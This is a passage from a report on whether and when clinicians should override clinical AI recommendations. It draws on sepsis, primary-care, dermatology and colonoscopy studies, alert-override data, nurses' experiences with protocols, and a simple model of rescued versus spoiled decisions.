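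A recommendation can also influence a physician who stops it. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, while fluid shifted by 40 ml/h after unsafe advice and 80 ml/h after safe advice. For the physician in the sepsis case, who began with noradrenaline at 0.10 mcg/kg/min, a change of 0.08 would nearly double the dose or nearly stop the drug. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have given someone a chance to correct the dose.

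**Junior and senior physicians.** Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and more experienced physicians stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for seniors. When those requests are counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, again with no significant difference. Inexperience did little harm here because the juniors knew when to ask, but they could ask without waking anyone up or admitting to a consultant that they were unsure.

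In one of the two unsafe cases, once the physician had decided whether to stop the recommendation, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Her arguments covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position. Physicians kept to their decision 95% of the time. The only two who changed their minds were junior physicians, and both went from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

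Two physicians out of 38 are too few for a reliable estimate. The same researcher played the nurse every time, following a script, and the physicians did not know her. A nurse they had trusted for years might be much more persuasive. In a real unit, the nurse may also be the one who notices that a dose is wrong, and the experiment did not test whether a physician who had accepted an unsafe dose would listen to her.

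### Why the results differ

The results of the two main experiments are closer than their headline figures suggest. An error got through in about 29% of the flawed cases in one and 17% of the unsafe cases in the other. This comparison is rough because the two percentages measure different things, and several differences in study design could explain the remaining gap.

| | Qazi and colleagues | Festor and colleagues |
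|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Subtle errors in written diagnoses | Extreme doses of two drugs |
| Physician's own plan first | Not part of the design | Required |
| Preparation | 20 hours of AI training | A briefing on how far the tool had been tested |
| Time | 75 minutes for six cases | About 7 minutes per case, with no time pressure |
| Decision | Name the most likely diagnosis | Say whether to stop the treatment |

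The size of the error is probably the most important difference. An intensive care physician knows the usual range of noradrenaline doses and can recognise an extreme one immediately, but a doctor has to work through the case to find a false statement in a plausible diagnosis. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe may have inflated the stopping rate. Their result is good evidence that physicians catch gross errors, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would catch a dose that is wrong by a third.

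The physicians in the simulation also had to commit to a dose before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. This may help physicians resist wrong advice, but it does not guarantee that they will. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis from an image of the ear, then saw the AI's. When the two conflicted, they switched to the AI's answer 79.2% of the time. Committing first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a view, but did little if they saw them afterwards.

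A prior warning explains less than one might expect. Festor and colleagues told their physicians that the tool had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively, which reassures as much as it warns. The physicians in Pakistan had much more preparation. The wording of a warning may matter, however. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers used an AI to help sort patterns of light and dark cells. When the AI was wrong, volunteers who had been told it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time in the first phase, compared with 20% for those told the equivalent "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. This was an abstract task for non-clinicians, so trials with doctors, such as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, are a better guide to what works in medicine.

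Lack of time can't explain the difference between the two studies, because the physicians with the written cases had 12.5 minutes for each one, more than the physicians in the simulation were expected to need. The wording of the decision might explain it, because the question of whether to stop an automatic treatment, unlike a request for a diagnosis, invites a doctor to look for danger.

### When the errors are the system's own

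Planted errors let researchers control what goes wrong, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a system makes by itself. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, with scans and a short description, and showed some of the radiologists GPT-4's unedited diagnosis, including any errors the model had made.

When GPT-4 was wrong, the format of its advice made a large difference to how often the radiologists gave the same wrong answer. They did so 25% to 31% of the time when GPT-4 offered one diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when it listed five possible diagnoses with the wrong one at the top. Because the radiologists gave no answer of their own beforehand, these rates of agreement include some who would have made the same mistake unaided. But the wide spread suggests that doctors don't accept wrong advice at a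 fixed rate.

In the ear study, the AI was usually right. The final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where clinicians dropped their own answer for the AI's, but in only 31.7% of those where they rejected the AI's answer. With the AI's support, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician's initial diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had also reached.

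The more experienced ear specialists rejected the AI's advice more often. Professors accepted its answer in 65.8% of conflicts and senior residents in 84.0%. When professors rejected the answer, they were right only 42.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for senior residents. The two groups may be equally good at this, since the percentages come from just 26 and 30 rejections. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar problem among people examining the oesophagus for early cancer, who disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI supported it. An experiment that plants errors and counts only the ones clinicians catch will not measure how often they reject correct advice.

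### Learning from what happens to the patient

In real care, clinicians see what happens after their decisions, so they might notice over time that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with a fictitious disease and an unproven drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

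The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, physicians failed to realise that a drug had no effect.

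Following the labels could make them look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who watched only the recoveries would see the AI's prediction come true, although the difference came entirely from withholding the drug more often from the other patients. To find the error, the physician would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients were untreated.

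The experiment removed almost everything a doctor normally uses to question a label. The physicians took part through an online survey platform and had no examination, medical history or knowledge of the disease to draw on. With real patients they would have more reasons to doubt the AI. But they would also find it harder to learn from the results, which can take days to appear and depend on much besides the drug. In the sepsis case, if the physician accepts 250 ml/h and the patient survives, he never finds out whether she would have done better on 100 ml/h.

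## What do clinicians do with recommendations in real care?

Hospital software logs every alert and the clinician's response, so researchers can count thousands of overrides. The log doesn't record what the clinician would have done without the alert, or whether the alert or the clinician was right. To judge which was right, reviewers have to go back through the patient's notes, whereas researchers in the experiments with planted errors knew the correct answer in advance.

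### Drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a dose too high for weak kidneys. Doctors reject many of these warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on how often doctors do this and whether they are right to.

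*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of warnings about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 warnings (78.2%). Reviewers read the records behind 289 of those overrides and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of the appropriate overrides, the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly or was fluctuating around the drug's threshold.

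The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. Alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because they get so many, could explain some of this difference but probably not all of it, because the reviewers rated the heaviest overriders' decisions only slightly worse than other prescribers'.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, by contrast, most overrides rejected warnings that weren't clinically relevant. Researchers reviewed 382 warnings for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so at least 172 of the 200 warnings that doctors overrode were not. The researchers expected these drugs to produce poor warnings, so 7.3% is not a fair estimate for drug alerts in general. At least 154 of the 182 warnings that doctors did not override were also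 irrelevant, so the doctors weren't simply sorting good warnings from bad ones.

An override rate doesn't show whether clinicians are rejecting warnings out of sound judgement or fatigue. Suppose a system issues 1,000 warnings, of which 100 matter. A careful doctor might reject 790 of the useless warnings and 10 of the important ones. A tired doctor who dismisses four in five without reading them would reject 720 useless warnings and 80 important ones. Both doctors have an override rate of 80%, but the tired one has rejected eight times as many important warnings.

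### Sepsis warnings and false alarms

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed these failures because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

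*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It also reports that one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect that doctors already suspected sepsis.

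Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured how often a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems for the second version, and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

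The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version. A doctor who dismissed every flag would be right about at least 74% of those patients but would also ignore every true warning. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

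Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual test overstates how well the model performs. It uses each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff have to respond to scores as they arrive. In their data, the second version's performance was 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.72 and 0.83 over the whole hospital stay. Their study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

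### Does a prompt response save lives?

There is better evidence on this question from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins. Its designers worked closely with nurses and doctors, and in response to clinicians' feedback they made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports results from two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts, but did so within an hour for only 53%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Clinicians kept responding even though they disagreed with most of the alerts, which suggests that a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean clinicians are ignoring them.

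Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that about 14% of patients with a prompt confirmation died, compared with nearly 18% of the others.

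But nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Doctors take longer to confirm cases with vague symptoms and several other illnesses than cases with a fever and an obvious infection, and the patients with vague symptoms may be more likely to die whatever the doctor does. A crowded ward can also delay both the confirmation and the rest of the patient's care.

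Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis, with a mortality of 12%, and 100 have puzzling symptoms, with a mortality of 20%. Suppose also that how quickly doctors confirm the alert has no effect on mortality. If they promptly confirm it for 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the puzzling ones, mortality is 14.7% in the prompt group and 18% in the slow group. The alert did not cause this 3.3-point gap, which arises because the prompt group has a larger share of obvious cases.

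The TREWS study adjusted for measured differences between patients, so the gap it found is harder to dismiss. It couldn't adjust for what the record doesn't capture, such as how ill a patient looked. Such differences could exaggerate the benefit of a quick response, or hide some of it if doctors responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death. And since all the patients had an alert, the comparison is about responding quickly to TREWS and gives little evidence of how they would have done in a hospital without it.

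Randomised trials deal with this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Randomisation gives more confidence that the alert caused this difference, though the difference is in speed of treatment, not survival.

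CONCERN, another warning system, is designed to detect signs that staff are already worried, such as a nurse measuring vital signs more often than scheduled. Epic's first model picked up clinicians' suspicion by accident. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason says a randomised trial found significantly lower mortality and less sepsis.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

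Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a supervised year. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the software sends the notes to the model whenever the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It then displays a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Even after acknowledging a red pop-up, the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

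From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those officers would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then brought in coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and showed officers how they ranked on unresolved red warnings. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

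The officers kept the formal power to reject a warning, but the ranking counted a well-reasoned rejection the same as a careless one. Penda's reviewers had found the red warnings generally good, which makes the pressure easier to defend than it would be for a tool with Epic's rate of false alarms.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the records of a random sample of visits. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report for the main study period.

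| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

Nearly half the visits with the tool still had a treatment error by this standard. Even when the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, the reviewing physicians found an error in 33.6% of cases, so an officer can't rely on a green rating to mean the treatment is correct. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. The physicians also saw only the notes, so an officer who writes fuller notes after a prompt can look more competent without treating the patient any better.

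In a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of patients seen by officers with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A trial with patient outcomes as its main measure began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda technical support and computing credits but had no role in the research.

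Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helps patients recover, but its planned size was only enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

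The records did improve. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis or treatment plan. But the tool made no clear difference to correct antibiotic use or to the treatment of high blood pressure.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases. In at least 484 of the 716 other cases, the officer had followed the advice fully or partly. Since most of the advice was sound, the panel probably thought these officers hadn't followed enough of it.

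Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may show what happens when managers don't push clinicians to use it. Individual patients can still benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping her find a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Such cases are too rare to noticeably change an average across thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

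### Who can override in practice?

A Penda officer who disagrees with a warning can acknowledge it and carry on, but a nurse in a US hospital often has to follow a protocol that the hospital has attached to the alert.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was about to receive an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and realised that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

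The software only raised an alarm. The protocol required staff to act on the alarm, and the charge nurse enforced that requirement. Hart had the best information about the patient but no recognised authority to act on it, so his objection was treated as disobedience until a doctor happened to agree. The hospital declined to comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

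Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for one of her patients and was sure that the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

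Some of these limits predate AI. Nurses generally can't prescribe, but a protocol lets them start urgent treatment without waiting for a doctor, which saves lives when the alert is right. Requiring a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol can catch a nurse's mistake, but it also means that rejecting the alert takes more effort than following it. *Human–machine teaming* and similar studies count clinicians' responses on a screen, so they can miss a nurse who disagreed but followed the protocol anyway.

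Clinicians may have to spend time evaluating an alert even when they are free to dismiss it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its tools and that decisions remain with the care team.

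Nurses who have to persuade a doctor also need a reason. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a sepsis system that gave no explanation for its alerts. Nurses gathered extra information to prepare for calling the doctor, and some staff made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed the system searched the record for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than they were.

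It is hard to know how common these conflicts are. American Nurse cites a union survey of 2,300 nurses. Among those who worked where AI heavily directs care, 69% said the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it. A union campaigning on the issue may hear more from nurses with complaints, so the survey is better evidence that these conflicts happen than of how common they are.

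### Working without the AI again

A clinician who is free to override AI advice still needs the skill to recognize when it is wrong. The best-known evidence that AI might erode that skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviewed for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

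At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that detects polyps, as part of a trial that then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction with those done without it afterwards, when the doctors had got used to having it. These 1,443 procedures took place between September 2021 and March 2022, according to ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*.

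The Decoder reports that 19 experienced doctors carried out these procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The random assignment prevented doctors from saving the AI for their difficult patients. But it began only when the AI arrived, so it can't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones. A change in patients, workload or staffing over the winter could also have lowered the rate. The study covered only one AI system, and a few months is a short time to lose a skill built over years.

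The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised to find a larger fall at centres with higher starting rates and concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary rates in the next even when nothing has changed, which could also explain the larger fall.

The doctors may also have kept their skill but used it less. They knew when the AI was off, and may have searched less carefully because they were used to it pointing out suspicious spots. The result for the patient is the same, but attention may recover faster than skill. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for months and others to work without it, then test all of them without it.

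AI might also teach clinicians. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. The officers who saw the warnings seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. But nobody switched the tool off to see whether the improvement lasted, and some of the drop may have come from officers learning to write notes that were less likely to trigger a warning.

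If skill does fade, it will matter most when the AI is wrong. A doctor who searches less carefully does little harm while the AI marks every adenoma, but when it misses one, the patient depends on the doctor to see it. After a year of starting from the number on the screen, the physician in the sepsis case might have no estimate of his own to compare it with.

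## When does a right to override improve the decision?

The right to override an AI system makes decisions more accurate only if physicians correct more errors than they introduce. That depends on how often the system is right, how well physicians tell its good advice from its bad advice, and what they do when they override it.

### Rescued and spoiled decisions

Five probabilities are enough to work this out:

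- *a* is the chance that the system's advice is right.
- *u* is the chance that the physician overrides right advice.
- *v* is the chance that the physician overrides wrong advice.
- *s* is the chance that the physician's replacement is still right after overriding right advice, which can happen when a patient has more than one good treatment.
- *q* is the chance that the replacement is right after overriding wrong advice.

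If everyone simply followed the system, a share *a* of decisions would be right. Overrides spoil a share *au*(1 − *s*) and rescue a share (1 − *a*)*vq*, so physician and system together are right with probability

*a* − *au*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*vq*

and they beat the system alone when

(1 − *a*)*vq* > *au*(1 − *s*)

In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, the rates at which physicians stopped safe and unsafe recommendations give *u* = 0.29 and *v* = 0.83. The experiment did not establish how often the physicians' own doses were right, so suppose that *s* and *q* are both 0.8. The two sides are then equal when *a* = 0.664 ÷ (0.664 + 0.058), or about 92%. Overriding helps if the system is less accurate than that and hurts if it is more accurate. For every 1,000 recommendations:

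| Accuracy of the system | Decisions rescued | Decisions spoiled | Right with the system alone | Right with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 266 | 35 | 600 | 831 |
| 90% | 66 | 52 | 900 | 914 |
| 95% | 33 | 55 | 950 | 928 |
| 98% | 13 | 57 | 980 | 936 |

Physicians behave the same way in every row. When the system is more accurate, they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake.

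The 92% threshold is only an illustration. Stopping a dose is not quite the same as replacing it, and 83% is a generous estimate for errors less extreme than those in the simulation. The experiment was also small, and the threshold ranges from 89% to 95% across its 95% confidence intervals for *u* and *v*.

The assumed values make a bigger difference. If *s* and *q* were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the threshold would drop to 74%. The value of *s* depends largely on the kind of decision. In sepsis, a physician who rejects one good plan may well choose another good one. A diagnosis usually has one right answer, so anyone who rejects it is wrong and *s* is 0. With the other values unchanged, overriding would then help only if the system was less than 70% accurate.

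*u* and *v* would also change as a system improved. Its remaining errors would probably be subtler, so doctors would catch fewer of them. Its good advice might also look stranger. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system that improves on current practice has to recommend things doctors would not ordinarily do, often without giving a reason. Doctors could then reject more of its correct advice. Both changes would lower the threshold.

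### When some errors do more harm

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let *w* be the harm that a typical rescue prevents, divided by the harm that a typical spoiled decision causes. Overriding then reduces total harm when

*w*(1 − *a*)*vq* > *au*(1 − *s*)

With the same figures, the threshold rises from 92% to 96% if *w* is 2, 98% if it is 5 and 99% if it is 10. It falls to 85% if *w* is 0.5, which means that spoiled decisions do twice as much harm as rescues prevent.

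A high value of *w* is plausible in sepsis, where saving a patient from a huge overdose of noradrenaline matters more than losing a slightly better rate of fluid. If the system is 95% accurate and *w* is 5, overriding lowers the accuracy of decisions to 93% but prevents about three times as much harm as it causes. A low value is plausible for a system whose errors are mostly small and whose good advice is urgent, since a mistaken override could delay treatment.

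The formula also gives physicians no credit for making an error less severe. If a physician replaces a tenfold overdose with a dose that is slightly too high, the formula counts both doses as wrong, although the override may have saved the patient's life. A hospital would therefore need to know how severe the AI system's and the physicians' errors were, which most trials of diagnostic accuracy do not report. Even with that information, accuracy and harm may not be the only grounds for deciding who should have authority.

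### Physicians, models and the two together

The condition compares the physician and system as a pair with the system alone. A hospital also needs the pair to do better than the physician alone, or it has no reason to buy the system. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair does better than either one alone.

In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 US physicians worked through difficult diagnostic vignettes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score for reasoning was 76% among physicians with GPT-4 and 74% among those with only conventional references, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Goh's team proposed that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

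A second trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, ran from November 2023 to April 2024 and gave 92 physicians open-ended questions about what to do next for a patient. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 helped this time, with a gain of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), though physicians took about two extra minutes per case. The different tasks or scoring could explain why the two trials disagree. Questions with several acceptable answers also give physicians more room to reject a suggestion and still be right.

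*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that extends well beyond medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. As one would expect from the condition, the combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

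*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused Goh's diagnostic vignettes and scoring to test whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would improve diagnosis. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 US physicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers and saw its opinion.

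Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used conventional references. The difference between the two AI orders was not significant, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that affect care most directly, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

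GPT-4 alone averaged 87% in the main results, though the abstract gives 90%. Physicians working with the AI did not beat that score, whether they saw the AI first or second, but the trial found no significant difference between them and the AI alone. Their gain over unaided physicians is more convincing but probably a little inflated. The 75% for unaided physicians comes from the first answers of those who saw the AI second, so that group's improvement includes any gain from simply reconsidering the case. The scores can't be used in the formula because they grade several parts of each answer instead of counting right and wrong decisions.

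The trial also found a problem with asking the AI second. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. The AI had instructions to ignore the physician's answer, but apparently the answer still influenced its output. A physician who sees the AI repeat a wrong diagnosis may take it as independent confirmation and be less likely to override it.

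If the AI gives its advice first, physicians may accept more of it, whether right or wrong, which lowers both *u* and *v*. This improves decisions if the system is accurate but worsens them if it is poor. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to commit to a judgement first. It also found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones and that teams rarely achieved full complementarity.

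**One trial fits the formula.** In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians from 21 countries multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical texts before answering, and could change their answer. The share of right answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 right answers.

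CORA did better alone. The published counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. They also show where physicians lost ground:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

Physicians corrected a wrong recommendation from CORA in 31 decisions and replaced a right one with a wrong answer in 67, so the pair got 36 fewer answers right than CORA alone. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they were not simply deferring to it. But such cases were rare, because CORA made only 92 wrong recommendations and the physicians' own answers were also wrong in 44 of those cases. None of those 44 ended with the right answer.

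Each question had only one correct answer, so *s* is 0. Physicians' final answers were wrong in 10.4% of cases where the advice was correct, and correct in 33.7% of cases where the advice was wrong. At those rates, overriding would help only if the system was less than about 76% accurate, well below the 92% in the sepsis illustration.

CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, which a hospital can run on its own computers. With GPT-5 in its place, the system correctly answered 93.0% of a larger set of similar questions. If physicians overrode GPT-5 at the same rates, the pair's projected accuracy would be about 86%. The stronger model would therefore make the pair more accurate but leave it 7 points behind the system alone, up from 5. The trial tested only questions for which CORA had found enough relevant material, barred physicians from using other references, and gave them no patient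 to examine or talk to. These restrictions removed much of what a physician might know that the system does not.

Together, these trials support giving physicians advice from a good model, but they do not show that physicians' review makes the model's answers more accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of physicians with LLMs and likewise found that the pair did not consistently beat the model alone. They called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. All of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, and higher model accuracy would make the condition harder to meet.

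### Different cases, different accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large differences between patients. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients before showing its advice to any physician. They estimated how well patients would have done under its recommendations by giving more weight to periods in which the real doctors had done what it would have recommended. Their score combined survival with changes in how ill the patient was.

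Overall, the system scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors. It scored 1.43 points lower than they did when its plausible treatments were very different, and 2.98 points lower when the patient had abnormal results in at least five groups of tests. These two deficits could be due to chance, but the system did significantly worse in both types of case than in the remaining cases.

Severity of illness made almost no difference to the system's estimated advantage, which was 2.37 points among the sickest patients, close to its overall result. A hospital that let physicians take over whenever a patient was very ill would therefore often choose the wrong cases. Conflicting treatment options were a better sign that the system might do poorly.

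The six vignettes in the later experiment came from these harder cases, in which the system's single recommendation was usually not optimal, so it was easy for physicians to improve on it. They did so mainly through their choice of alternative. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of decisions in which physicians chose that exact plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was good, they chose a neighbouring plan much less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they tended to choose one more often (38.8% against 25.5%), although that increase could be due to chance. In the formula, their skill appears more in *q* than in the gap between *u* and *v*.

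### Learning to defer

If a system's accuracy varies predictably from case to case, authority could vary too. In a design called learning to defer, developers train a system both to make recommendations and to choose which cases to hand to a clinician. For each patient, the system estimates its own chance of being right, *m*, and the clinician's chance, *h*. If *k* is the cost of the clinician's time on the same scale, it hands over the case when

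*h* − *k* > *m*

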